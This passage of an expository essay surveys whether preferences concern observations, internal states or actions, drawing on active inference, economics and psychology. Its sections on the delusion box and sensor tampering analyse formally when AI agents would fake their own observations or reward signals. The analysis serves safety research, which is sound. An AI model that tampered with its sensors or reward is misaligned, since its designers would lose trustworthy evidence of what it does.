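Active inference is a theory of the brain meant to explain behaviour without reward. It gives the agent a *prior preference*, a probability distribution over observations in which the ones it wants have high probability. The agent acts to make its observations resemble that distribution. In *Active inference* (2019), the log preference log P(o) replaces the reward for observation o, and adding a constant to it has no effect. According to the paper, one can read a reward function as a log preference and vice versa, but matching a distribution is a different aim from maximising reward.

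An invented example shows the difference. A café customer's prior preference gives probability 0.8 to the taste of coffee and 0.2 to the taste of tea. If she maximised the expected value of log P(o), she would order coffee every time. If she instead tries to match the distribution, she minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(o)·ln[Q(o)/P(o)],

where Q(o) is the chance of tasting o under her plan. Always ordering coffee gives a divergence of ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, and always ordering tea gives about 1.61. Ordering coffee with probability 0.8 gives zero, so she prefers this mixture to either drink for certain. Nobody who maximises expected utility can strictly prefer it, because the expected utility of a mixture lies between the utilities of its parts. Her preferences violate the independence axiom, so her prior preference is not, strictly speaking, a utility function.

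A modeller must also decide what the preferences should be. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes observations as a convenient domain because the modeller needs only "snapshots" of the environment in the desired state. Other work places the preferences on the agent's internal states or borrows a reward function. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), researchers commonly treat the reward signal as the observation the agent desires, and have largely overlooked how the choice of preferences affects what the agent learns. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) instead learns the preferences from an expert's behaviour, which makes the task a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

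### A model of drivers

Wei, McDonald and colleagues applied the theory to human drivers in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (2023). They used drone recordings of a 175-metre stretch of highway in China and selected 1,254 trajectories, averaging 14 seconds, in which one car followed another within 60 metres without changing lanes.

The modelled driver observes the distance to the car ahead, the difference in speed, and how quickly that car is growing in her field of view. She sorts what she sees into 20 categories, which serve as the model's states, and uses Bayes' rule to update her belief about which one she is in. Her preferences are a distribution P̃(s) over these categories, from which a preference over observations follows:

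P̃(o) = Σ P̃(s)·P(o | s).

She tends to choose accelerations that keep a quantity called expected free energy low over the next few seconds. For a single step it is

EFE = E[D(b′ ‖ P̃)] + E[H(o′)],

where b′ is her belief about the next state and H(o′) measures her uncertainty about the next observation. The divergence draws her towards situations she prefers, and the uncertainty term steers her away from situations in which she cannot tell what she will see.

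Wei and colleagues had to estimate both a driver's preferences and her beliefs about traffic from the same recorded accelerations, which cannot separate the two on their own. A driver who stays close to the car ahead may like a short gap, or she may expect the gap to widen. The researchers therefore favoured beliefs that predicted the recorded traffic well, in effect assuming that drivers' expectations are fairly accurate. In the resulting model, the most preferred observation was a gap of 18 metres, with no difference in speed and no change in the apparent size of the car ahead.

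They compared the model with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that moves a driver towards a desired speed and gap, and with two neural networks trained to copy drivers' accelerations. One network used only the current observation, and the other also used earlier ones. They tested the models on unseen cars in the same lanes and on 100 trajectories from the opposite lanes, where traffic was faster and less dense. In the simulations, each model controlled a car behind a recorded one.

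| How the active inference model did | Against the Intelligent Driver Model | Against the network without memory | Against the network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next acceleration, same lanes | Better | Better | Better |
| Predicting the next acceleration, opposite lanes | Better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Matching the human path in simulation, both sets of lanes | Better | Worse | Better |
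| Avoiding crashes in simulation, same lanes | Worse | Worse | Both varied widely between training runs |

In simulation, Wei and colleagues' model sometimes crashed and the Intelligent Driver Model never did. Their conclusion that their model beat the Intelligent Driver Model "on all metrics" overlooks this. They traced one of the crashes to the model's beliefs, because the training data contained no crashes and the model failed to recognise one coming. When they replaced the learned beliefs with simple physics and kept the preferences, the crashes stopped, but the simulated paths resembled the human ones less closely. This is some evidence that preferences estimated with one set of beliefs can be reused with another.

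The study doesn't show that drivers care about what they see rather than about the road. On this highway, a gap that looked 18 metres long was about 18 metres long, and drivers could make it look safe only by making it safe. A driver who wanted to avoid a collision could have produced the same accelerations.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between an observation-based agent and the rest of its environment, to see what the agent would do if it could control its own observations. The environment produces an observation o^e, the box applies a function d, and the agent receives d(o^e). At first d changes nothing, but at every step the agent can rewrite the code for d as well as take an ordinary action. Their agents are versions of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and that no real computer could run. Ring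 and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be almost sure the box exists.

The reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p per step. Leaving it alone gives at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), which allows for full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. For r̄ = 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

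A goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It sets the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If faking success takes two steps and achieving it takes five, the agent will use the box once p exceeds 2^(2−5), or one eighth. A prediction-seeking agent receives utility for predicting its next observation correctly, so it uses the box to replace a complicated world with a predictable sequence.

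The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by making observations that rule out hypotheses about its environment. Ring and Orseau argue that it would not use the box consistently, because the box can show it only the output of the box's program, from which it learns nothing about the outside world. This agent's utility is also computed from its history of actions and observations, so a utility function of this kind encourages delusion only if faked observations score as well as real ones. Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

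Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) objects more generally that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal. Even if a designer rewards an agent for achieving what people want, the agent will pursue those things only until it finds a more rewarding way of changing its environment. Dewey suggested that agents should instead learn what to value, treating their observations as evidence about an unknown utility function rather than as the thing to maximise.

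### Delusion without observation-based utility

An agent that learns its values from evidence can still have an incentive to fake that evidence. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing has utility −1 and a 1/3 chance that it has utility 1. A neutral position has utility 0 either way. By the agent's present beliefs, losing has an expected utility of −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so it should choose the neutral position. But suppose it can lose and also make its sensor report a reward of 1. If it takes the report at face value, it will become certain that losing has utility 1. An agent that evaluates actions by the beliefs it will hold afterwards will therefore choose to lose and tamper with the sensor. Environment-based Alice avoids this mistake with the pill because she judges it by the beliefs she has before taking it. Everitt and Hutter's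 remedy is to allow only actions that would leave the agent's beliefs about the right utility function unchanged on average.

They also show that a utility function over world states can favour delusion directly, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. Their example is

u_RL(s) = d_s(u′(s)),

where u′(s) is the inner reward in state s and d_s is what the sensors do to it in that state. This function gives its highest value to states in which the sensors always report 1. If the utility function ignores the condition of the sensors, the direct incentive to tamper with them disappears. Similarly, Alice's phone is an object in the world. If she values the state in which it displays good news, her utility function is formally environment-based, yet she will buy the message filter. Hibbard's proposal to define utility over a learned model of the world has the same limit: it helps only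 if the function values something beyond the sensors.

### Two kinds of wireheading

Computer scientists often call all of this wireheading. Hibbard traces the name to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which rats neglected eating in order to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. The rats were changing their internal states, whereas the chess agent changes its sensor readings.

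Xu and Hubinger distinguish an agent with internal-state-based utility, which might put a wire in its brain, from an agent with observation-based utility, which might build itself a virtual reality. The first agent may also fake its observations, because they affect its internal states, but the second usually has no reason to alter its internal states.

They then ask whether an agent that values only its own actions is wireheading when it performs them. Neither yes nor no seems reasonable, which they take as a hint that the concept is confused. The word "wireheading" also implies that something has gone wrong, but an agent that uses the delusion box is, from its own point of view, "just doing its job", as Ring and Orseau put it. It fails only by its designer's standard. A model of a person needs no such standard. It can describe which link she would be willing to break, the one between the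 world and her observations or the one between her observations and her feelings.

### What people want from films and headsets

Entertainment is the most obvious candidate for a human preference over observations. People pay to see events that never happened, pay more for a sharper picture, and wear virtual reality headsets that replace their view of the room. But someone who enjoys a shipwreck in a film would be horrified to see the same images in a live broadcast, so her enjoyment depends on what she believes she is watching.

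One could defend the observation-based reading by assigning utility to her whole history of observations, including the ticket she bought and the opening titles. A history can also explain why she tires of a film after seeing it ten times. But suppose a drug removed all her excitement and amusement while leaving the sights and sounds of the film unchanged. Most cinema-goers would probably not buy a ticket then, though this is a guess. If she wouldn't either, she was paying for the feelings, and the observations were a means of producing them.

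The questionnaire results also count against a purely observation-based account. More of Hindriks and Douven's participants accepted the mood-lifting pill, which leaves perception unchanged, than accepted the experience machine. Someone who cared only about pleasant observations would prefer the machine.

People take their headsets off, but this is harder to interpret. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite an agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified version of this case, the reinforcement-learning agent uses the box and otherwise acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A gamer who stops playing to eat and earn her rent might therefore still care only about what she sees in the game. A better test would be whether she would accept convincing fake messages from her family if her food and rent were secure.

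Ring and Orseau compare the delusion box to human drug use. They note that the reinforcement-learning agent, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and receive information from the world. They consider the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents closer to the human case, because these agents have to blind themselves to the world. But many drugs appeal to people mainly because of the feelings they produce, so drug use fits a utility function over internal states better than one over observations, except perhaps for hallucinogens.

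Birdwatching is a better example of caring about an observation. A birdwatcher who wants to see a rare warbler isn't satisfied with knowing it is in the wood, and a perfect hologram of it wouldn't count as a sighting. She may travel for hours to see a drab bird that gives her little pleasure. In Xu and Hubinger's notation, her utility function has the domain {E, O}, because it depends on both the bird being there and her seeing it. She would have no use for a delusion box, because it would only fake the sighting.

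## Preferences over beliefs and feelings

A filmgoer who pays for excitement and a patient who asks for an anaesthetic both want to be in a certain internal state. The anaesthetic is the clearer case because it removes the pain without changing what the surgeon does. *Values*, a short introduction to how theorists represent an agent's goals, also uses pain as its example of an internal state people have preferences about. It points out that an agent with such preferences needs a model of the world that includes itself.

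Hardly anyone disputes that people care about pain, but psychological hedonism makes the much stronger claim that people ultimately care only about pleasure and pain. Economists once came close to this view. According to *Choice and the relative pleasure of consequences* (2000), Jevons, Walras, Menger and Marshall based their nineteenth-century theories on the idea that utility is a psychological quantity, measurable in its own right. Twentieth-century representation theorems let economists stop asking what utility consists of. Later economists who reintroduced feelings treated them as one of the things a utility function can depend on.

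### Reward as a return to balance

The simplest internal-state-based models concern the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability*, start from the fact that animals keep quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and hydration near a set point. They define a *drive* D, which measures how far the body is from its set points, and take the reward for an action to be the fall in drive that it causes:

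r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1}),

where H_t is the state of the body at time t.

For a single quantity h with a set point h*, a simple choice of drive is D = (h* − h)². Suppose a glass of water raises a woman's hydration by one unit. If she is three units short, her drive falls from 9 to 4 and the reward is 5. If she is one unit short, the reward is 1, and if she is already at the set point, it is −1. The glass of water is the same each time, so a utility function over drinks alone could not give these values.

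One might worry that such a person would make herself thirsty in order to enjoy drinking. But going from the set point to two units short costs her 4, and drinking her way back earns only 4. Since she discounts later rewards, she ends up worse off. More generally, adding up the discounted rewards gives

Σ γ^t·r_t = D(H₀) − (1 − γ)·Σ γ^t·D(H_{t+1}),

where γ is the discount factor. Her starting point H₀ is fixed, so maximising reward is the same as keeping the body close to its set points over time, as Keramati and Gutkin proved.

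Food takes a long time to digest, though, and an animal has to learn quickly which foods are worth eating. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain estimates a food's effect on the body from its taste and other sensory qualities. This fits experiments in which animals found food less rewarding when it reached the stomach through a tube. It also makes it harder to say whether the utility function is over internal states or observations. If the estimate produces the reward, an animal that drinks a calorie-free sweet solution is responding to an observation that normally signals a change in its body.

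### Feelings about what has not happened yet

People also have feelings about the future. A patient waiting for an operation may be frightened for weeks, and her fear is unpleasant however the operation turns out. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to cover such feelings by defining utility over psychological states, which depend partly on how likely the person currently thinks various outcomes are. The person still maximises the expected value of this utility.

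Caplin and Leahy show that anticipatory feelings can make a person's plans inconsistent over time. Suppose a woman will choose in August between a gentle hike, which would give her a utility of 5, and a difficult climb, which would give her 6. If she expects to climb, she will spend July dreading it, which lowers her utility by 2. In July she therefore prefers the hike, because the climb is worth only 4 after subtracting the dread. But by August the dread is over, so she chooses the climb. If she foresees this choice, she will dread the climb in July, so she would pay to commit herself to the hike. Someone who saw only her choice in August would conclude that she preferred the climb.

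Caplin and Leahy also apply their theory to share prices. If owning shares makes an investor anxious, she will demand a higher return than she would if she cared only about how much money she ends up with.

### What other people expect

Many feelings depend on what other people believe. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, credit Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989) with seeing that traditional game theory handles such feelings badly. In a traditional game, each player's utility depends only on what the players do. In a psychological game, it can also depend on the players' beliefs, including beliefs about each other's beliefs (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019, *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*).

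Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti illustrate this with a woman who sends a friend either flowers or chocolates and enjoys surprising him. Let q be the probability he gives to flowers. Her utility is 1 − q if she sends flowers and q if she sends chocolates, so she sends whichever he thinks less likely. If he can work out her plan, no definite choice is stable, because he would come to expect it. The only equilibrium is for her to choose each gift with probability one half. In a traditional game where only one person acts, some definite choice is always at least as good as any other, even when others predict it.

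Guilt works in a similar way. Suppose Ben owes a neighbour $10, she cannot force him to repay, and he thinks she assigns probability α to his repaying. If he keeps the money, he gains 10 but feels guilt of 10θα for disappointing her, where θ measures how sensitive he is to guilt. He repays when θα is greater than 1. With θ = 1.5, he repays if he thinks she is more than two-thirds sure that he will. Repaying transfers the same $10 whatever she expects, so a utility function over money could not explain why his choice depends on what he thinks she expects.

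*Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2022) reviews models of this kind for emotions, reciprocity, image concerns and self-esteem. The domain of the utility function varies among these motives. Self-esteem depends on a person's beliefs about herself, which are internal states, whereas a wish for a good reputation concerns what other people think of her, which is part of the world from her point of view. Ben's guilt could concern either the world or his internal state, because he may mind his neighbour's disappointment or only the discomfort of thinking about it.

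The theory also covers only part of what emotions do. Bocconi University's *Psychological game theory when emotions enter equation* notes that it treats emotions as part of the players' utility and cannot yet model how anxiety or anger interferes with clear thinking. An angry man may refuse a good offer because he wants revenge, which the theory can model, or because he is too angry to work out what the offer is worth, which it cannot.

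### When a free test is worth refusing

Preferences over beliefs can affect how a person treats information. Let p be the probability she assigns to being healthy, and let v(p) be her utility from holding that belief. Suppose p is 0.5, and she can take a free, perfectly accurate test that wouldn't change her treatment or anything else she does. Her utility is v(0.5) if she doesn't take the test, and is equally likely to be v(1) or v(0) if she does.

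| Utility of the belief | Without the test | With the test | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(p) = p | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent |
| v(p) = √p | 0.707 | 0.5 | Refuses it |
| v(p) = p² | 0.25 | 0.5 | Seeks it |

The square root rises steeply near zero, so this person values even a little hope highly, and losing it would hurt her more than certainty of good health would please her. With the squared function, she is uncomfortable unless she is nearly certain of good health, so she would rather know. The result holds for any test, provided she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, because the test then spreads out her belief without changing the average of p, as with the test of Alice's sister. This spread lowers the average of v if v bends downwards and raises it if v bends upwards.

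Someone who cares only about her health has no reason to refuse free information, and she will want it if it can improve her decision. Suppose she has a 50% chance of being ill, and a free test would tell her whether she is. Treatment gives her a utility of 0.8 whether or not she is ill, while going without gives her 1 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill. Without the test, she takes the treatment and gets 0.8. With the test, she takes it only if she is ill, and her expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Free information can't make her worse off in expectation, because she can always ignore it.

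A preference over beliefs can outweigh this benefit. If the same woman adds w·√p to her utility, the test raises her utility by 0.1 through the better decision and lowers it by 0.207w through her feelings, so she refuses it when w is greater than about 0.48. Refusing a free test that would help is stronger evidence of belief-based utility than refusing a useless one, which a person might do to save trouble.

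### Huntington disease

Huntington disease is a fatal inherited brain disorder. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene. A blood test has been able to identify carriers since 1993, but there is no cure. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the test when they joined the study. Investigators interviewed them about every nine months and examined them for signs of the disease, but did not share the results with them.

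In ten years about 7% of them took the test, about 5% before showing any signs. The laboratory charged only $200–300. The result would also have been useful, since people who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not. Asked why they had not taken the test, 60% said that a preference for living with uncertainty was an important reason, compared with 20% for the financial cost and 8% for the time it took. Fear of losing insurance could be another reason, but testing was only slightly more common in Canada, which has national health care, than in the United States (7% against 5%).

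A square-root function like the woman's doesn't explain these people's beliefs. She skips the test too, but she still believes, correctly, that her chance of being healthy is 0.5. The people in the study were far too optimistic. Untested people whose signs made an investigator more than 99% confident that they had the disease put their own risk at 52% on average, and 11% of them said there was no chance that they carried the gene. They also acted on their optimism. Even when their symptoms put the risk above 90%, their decisions about pregnancy, divorce and finances did not differ significantly from those of people who knew they were free of the disease.

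Oster and colleagues explain this with a model adapted from Brunnermeier and Parker, in which an untested person can believe whatever makes her happy but must act on that belief. Let q be the true probability that she has the disease, L the loss she suffers if she is ill but has lived as if she were healthy, δ the weight she gives to looking forward to the future, and C the cost of the test. Over the range of risks at which an untested person lives as if she were healthy, the value of testing is

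q·(L − δ) − C.

With probability q, the test reveals that she is ill. She then avoids a loss of L because she can plan properly, but she loses a happy expectation worth δ. If q = 0.5, L = 0.4 and δ = 0.3, the test is worth 0.05 before its cost, compared with 0.2 if she gained nothing from anticipation. When δ is at least as large as L, she will refuse even a free test. When L is larger than δ, the value of testing rises with q, which fits the finding that people with clearer signs were more likely to take the test.

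In this model, the utility of anticipation, v, is linear. The patient refuses the test because once she knew the result, she could no longer believe something better. People can therefore avoid information even if v isn't curved, provided that they can influence what they believe. Oster and colleagues also considered a model by Botond Kőszegi (2003) in which patients are averse to information but have accurate beliefs. They rejected it because it could not produce the patients' over-optimistic estimates.

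People who tell an interviewer that they have no chance of carrying the gene may be expressing a hope or avoiding an unwelcome subject rather than stating a belief. This is less likely because their decisions matched what they said. However, Huntington disease can itself affect judgement, and laboratory studies of wishful thinking have had mixed results. The figures given here are from the original paper by Oster and colleagues, who published a corrigendum in 2016.

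### Paying not to know

Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) studied information avoidance in a more controlled setting in *Fantasy and Dread*, after showing half their participants a video meant to improve their mood. According to Claremont Graduate University (2014), the participants were 194 sexually active people aged 18 to 25, who had their blood drawn and learned about two forms of the herpes virus. Type 1 causes cold sores, and type 2 mainly affects the genitals. Connecticut Public (2014) reports that the information included pictures of infected genitals, to make sure people would not want to have type 2. Participants could then have their blood tested or give up $10 to avoid the test.

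*Fantasy and Dread* reports that participants were three times more likely to avoid a test for herpes type 2, the more feared type, than a test for type 1. Nearly 7% refused the type 1 test, according to Claremont Graduate University. Participants could also pay to learn the result of a lottery early, even though knowing it would not help them make any decision. Nearly 43% paid when the prize was large and 17% when it was small.

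A single function can fit both results if it bends upwards for good prospects and downwards for bad ones. Let x be the expected value of the outcome, and let the feeling it causes be x² when x is positive and −x² when x is negative. Someone with an even chance of winning 10 feels 25 while she waits and an average of 50 if she finds out now, so she wants to know. With an even chance of losing 10, the figures are −25 and −50, so she would rather wait. For stakes of 2, the difference falls from 25 to 1, which fits the weaker demand for news about the small lottery.

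The participants had already given blood, so a fear of needles can't explain their refusals. But a young woman who learned that she had herpes might feel obliged to tell her partners, and she could be avoiding that conversation rather than the knowledge itself. This objection doesn't apply to the lottery, because its winner had nothing to do but wait. People other than American students also refuse valuable information, and they do so even when more than a small sum is at stake. Oster and colleagues mention a study in Malawi by Rebecca Thornton (2008), in which 20% of people did not collect their HIV results even though she would have paid them to do so.

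### Good news that is clear and bad news that is vague

People who avoid a definite answer may still accept a partial one. *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* (Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, 2023) compares clues that carry the same amount of information but distribute it differently. With a *positively skewed* clue, good news is rare but conclusive, and bad news leaves some hope. With a *negatively skewed* clue, bad news is rare but conclusive, and good news is only mildly reassuring.

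In their first experiment, 700 people each held a raffle ticket with an even chance of winning $10. An experimenter rolled a die and covered it with a cup. Participants won if the number on the die and the last digit of their ticket were both odd or both even. Each participant then chose between two computer programs that would generate a clue, saw the clue, and spent about 30 minutes answering unrelated questions before the experimenter announced the number. Because the die had already been rolled, nothing they learned could affect whether they won.

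Most people preferred positively skewed clues, and on average they were willing to pay more for them than for full information. Across three laboratory experiments with 1,182 participants and two field studies with 1,226, between 11% and 30% of people avoided the most informative option. The field studies offered genetic information about Alzheimer's risk and feedback on an intelligence test. The University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?* reports that almost everyone who refused highly accurate sources also refused negatively skewed ones, but a substantial share of them accepted positively skewed ones. *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, by Gauriot, Liu and colleagues, obtained the same results from the original data and confirmed the conclusions with different statistical tests.

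These choices can show things about the shape of v that a simple offer of a test can't. Suppose a positively skewed clue has a 0.25 chance of raising p from 0.5 to 1 and a 0.75 chance of lowering it to 1/3. Its negatively skewed counterpart has a 0.25 chance of lowering p to 0 and a 0.75 chance of raising it to 2/3. The last row below uses an invented function with v(0) = 0, v(1/3) = 0.6, v(1/2) = 0.65, v(2/3) = 0.7 and v(1) = 1.

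| Utility of the belief | No clue | Positive skew | Negative skew | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(p) = √p | 0.707 | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.5 |
| v(p) = p² | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Invented function | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.5 |

The person with the square-root function prefers positive to negative skew but would rather get no clue. The squared function doesn't distinguish between the skewed clues. Only the invented function matches the people who refuse a full answer and accept a positively skewed clue. It rises quickly when there is a little hope, changes slowly in the middle, and rises again near certainty. A doctor who wanted such a patient to learn something about her risk could offer a test that gives a definite all-clear when it can and otherwise leaves her uncertain.

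The sums in the laboratory were small and the wait was short, so curiosity or a taste for suspense may have affected choices there more than dread did. This is less of a concern in the field studies, but people who learn about their risk of Alzheimer's disease can change their plans, so their choices are less clearly due to a preference over beliefs alone.

### What choices about information leave open

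*Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) argues that putting beliefs into an expected utility function explains less than one might expect if people update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. This is partly because choices among honest sources of information don't reveal whether a person would like to be hopeful. Adding k·p to v(p), for any number k, changes the utility of every test, and of taking no test, by the same amount, because a test leaves the average of p unchanged.

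For example, a woman with v(p) = √p is happiest when sure she is healthy. A second woman, with v(p) = √p − 2p, has a utility of −1 when sure she is healthy and 0 when sure she is ill. The second woman refuses the test by exactly the same margin as the first, 0.207, because her utility is −0.293 without it and −0.5 on average with it. Any explanation of why the first woman avoids the test, such as that she is protecting her hopes, would also have to apply to the second, who has no such hopes.

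The same calculation shows that a *willingness* to be tested is weak evidence about the domain of someone's utility function. A woman who cares only about feeling sure that she is healthy, with v(p) = p, is indifferent to a test that cannot affect her health, and so is a woman who cares only about her health. They would choose differently if offered something like Alice's pill. Choices about honest information can reveal preferences over beliefs when v is curved, but detecting them when v is linear requires a way of changing beliefs without changing the facts.

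David Kreps and Evan Porteus (1978) built a theory in which people can prefer uncertainty to resolve earlier or later, and its axioms do not mention emotions. The theory can represent someone's refusal to take a test whether or not she reports dread, so the curvature of v does not prove that she has a feeling. Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, describes becoming "obsessed with testability" while working on psychological models. Such models do need some outside check if the modeller can choose any v after the fact.

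Defenders of belief-based utility can drop the assumption that causes the trouble, which is that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The people at risk of Huntington disease did not, and a model in which they influence their own beliefs predicts both their optimism and the decisions they based on it. Defenders can also use evidence other than choices among tests. If a woman says that she dreads the result, sleeps badly before the appointment and pays to postpone it, an explanation based on hope is much more plausible than one in which she secretly enjoys believing that she is ill. Even with Bayes' rule, a function v estimated from someone's choice between no test and a full test makes falsifiable predictions about skewed clues.

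### Choosing something that would make one less happy

People can care about both their feelings and other things. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, tested whether people would choose whatever they expected to make them happier. They asked respondents which of two options they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. In one pair, one job paid $80,000 a year and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 but allowed only about six.

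The answers usually agreed, but when they differed, they did so systematically. For example, respondents were more likely to choose the better-paid job than to expect it to make them happier. Their expectations about sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped predict their choices even after the researchers accounted for predicted well-being.

A hedonist could object that these choices were hypothetical, and that people may give the answer they think sensible. The same researchers later studied a real choice, asking 561 American medical students about the rankings of hospital training posts they had just submitted. The rankings again implied different trade-offs than the students' predictions of their own well-being did. Predicted life satisfaction matched the choices more closely than predicted happiness, which suggests that part of the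 gap in the earlier study depended on what the researchers meant by well-being.

A broader internal-state account can explain more of the gap. A sense of purpose and a feeling of control are states of mind, though not necessarily pleasures, so someone who gives up happiness for them may still have a utility function with domain {I}. Family happiness is harder to explain this way. A father might take a better-paid job so that his children can go to university, even though he expects it to make him more tired and less cheerful. He might do it to feel proud or to worry less about them, but then falsely believing that he had paid their fees would satisfy him just as well.

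## Preferences over one's own actions

The father who took a tiring job to pay his children's university fees may value providing for them himself, as well as their education and his own feelings. Suppose an anonymous donor offers to pay the fees instead. If the father only wants his children to study, he will accept. If he refuses, and would also refuse a drug that gave him a false memory of paying, it seems that his utility function has to include his own actions.

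Many duties have this form. In Kant's example, a murderer comes to a man's door and asks whether his friend is hiding inside. Kant held that the man must tell the truth if he cannot stay silent. A duty not to lie differs from a preference for fewer lies in the world, which is environment-based. Someone with that preference would tell one lie to stop five other people from lying, but someone with an action-based preference against lying would refuse. Promises work similarly. Alice would not keep her promise to visit her sister by sending a paid companion instead.

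The philosopher Paul Hurley argues that people confuse doing what is best with doing what brings about the best outcome. According to *Review of Paul Hurley Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2026), he points out that Kantians justify duties by values such as freedom and the worth of persons as ends in themselves, which an account of how good outcomes are may not capture. *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (May, 2014) surveys experiments suggesting that ordinary people often think similarly, tacitly applying rules about the nature of an act, the agent's intentions, and whether she uses another person as a means. Intentions are internal states, so a utility function that reflects such rules has the domain {I, A} rather than {A}. These experiments concern moral judgements, though, which people don't always act on.

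### How a choice comes about

Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) brings such concerns into economics by distinguishing two kinds of outcome. A *culmination outcome* is only the final result, while a *comprehensive outcome* also covers how the result came about, including who chose it. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he will not rush to take it himself. He would end up in the same chair either way, so the culmination outcome is the same, but he objects to grabbing it.

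In another of Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two, but takes nothing when it holds one. This violates a standard consistency condition, which requires an option chosen from a larger set to remain acceptable in any smaller set that contains it. The guest is willing to take an apple but not the last one, and a utility function over comprehensive outcomes can give these two acts different values. Treating the act as part of the outcome keeps her choices consistent, but it also makes it harder to say what kind of thing she values.

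People can care about how a decision is made even when they don't make it. A patient may accept that a donor kidney went to someone else if a fair lottery decided between them. Her preference is about how events unfolded, and she could have it without choosing anything. If she would also refuse to bribe the doctor running the lottery, even when her bribe would cancel out somebody else's, that preference is about her own conduct.

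### Warm glow

James Andreoni's *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) starts from a puzzle about charity. If donors cared only about the total a charity receives, they would cut their own gifts by about as much as others increased theirs. Andreoni let a donor's utility depend on the total G and, separately, on her own gift g, and called the second motive *warm glow*.

Each of the following invented donors has $100, keeps x, and would give $20 if nobody else gave anything. Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra dollar given matters less than the one before.

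| Motive | Utility | Gift if others give nothing | Gift if others give $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's total | x + 20·ln G | $20 | $5 |
| Her own gift | x + 20·ln g | $20 | $20 |
| Both | x + 10·ln G + 10·ln g | $20 | $15 |

We can't tell the donors apart from the first column of gifts alone. We can with the second column, because other people's money can replace a donor's contribution to the total but not her own act of giving.

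The formula doesn't specify which motive g represents. She may give in order to feel good, as the name "warm glow" suggests, which would make this a preference about her internal state, with giving as the means. She may give because she thinks she ought to, and feel nothing. Or she may want her neighbours to think well of her, which is a preference about the world. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values*, note that Andreoni later suggested that a social audience could underlie warm glow.

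A thought experiment can help separate these motives. Suppose a donor knows that a foundation will top up a charity to a fixed total whatever she gives, that nobody will learn of her gift, and that a drug will suppress any good feeling about it and make her forget it. If she still gives, the best remaining explanation is that she values the act. If she would rather keep her money and take a pill that produces the good feeling, she wanted the feeling. Most real donors probably have both motives. It seems reasonable to reserve "warm glow" for the feeling and use "duty" for the preference about the act.

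### Votes that change nothing

Voting raises the same problem on a larger scale. Let p be the chance that one vote decides an election, B the benefit to the voter if her side wins, c the cost of voting, and D the value she places on having voted. She votes if

p·B + D > c.

If p is one in ten million and she would pay $10,000 for her side to win, p·B is a tenth of a cent. If D were zero, almost any cost would keep her at home unless she greatly overestimates p.

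Such motives can also affect how a person votes. Suppose a voter gains a utility of 1 from supporting the option she considers morally right, but loses 10 if it wins, because it raises her taxes. If her vote has a probability p of deciding the result, she supports the option when 1 > 10p, that is, when p is below 10%, and opposes it when p is higher. Several research groups have tested this idea by varying the chance that a participant's vote would be decisive. *Ends versus Means* (Bénabou, Falk and Henkel, 2024) describes two such experiments. In both, the outcome of the vote and the act of voting itself influenced participants.

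Elections, however, are a poor way to isolate preferences over actions. Chen and Schonger point out that even a vote that doesn't change the result adds to a candidate's published share, which can affect how legitimate she seems. They also cite an experiment by DellaVigna and colleagues in which people voted partly to be able to tell others they had. A cleaner test would use an act that sometimes affects nobody and that nobody else learns about.

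### A gift that may go into the shredder

Chen and Schonger devised such a test. A person has an endowment w, writes down how much of it, d, to give to a charity, and seals the decision in an envelope. With probability p, the experimenter opens the envelope and carries out the decision. Otherwise the envelope goes into a shredder unread, and the charity receives a fixed amount k. The person knows p and k in advance.

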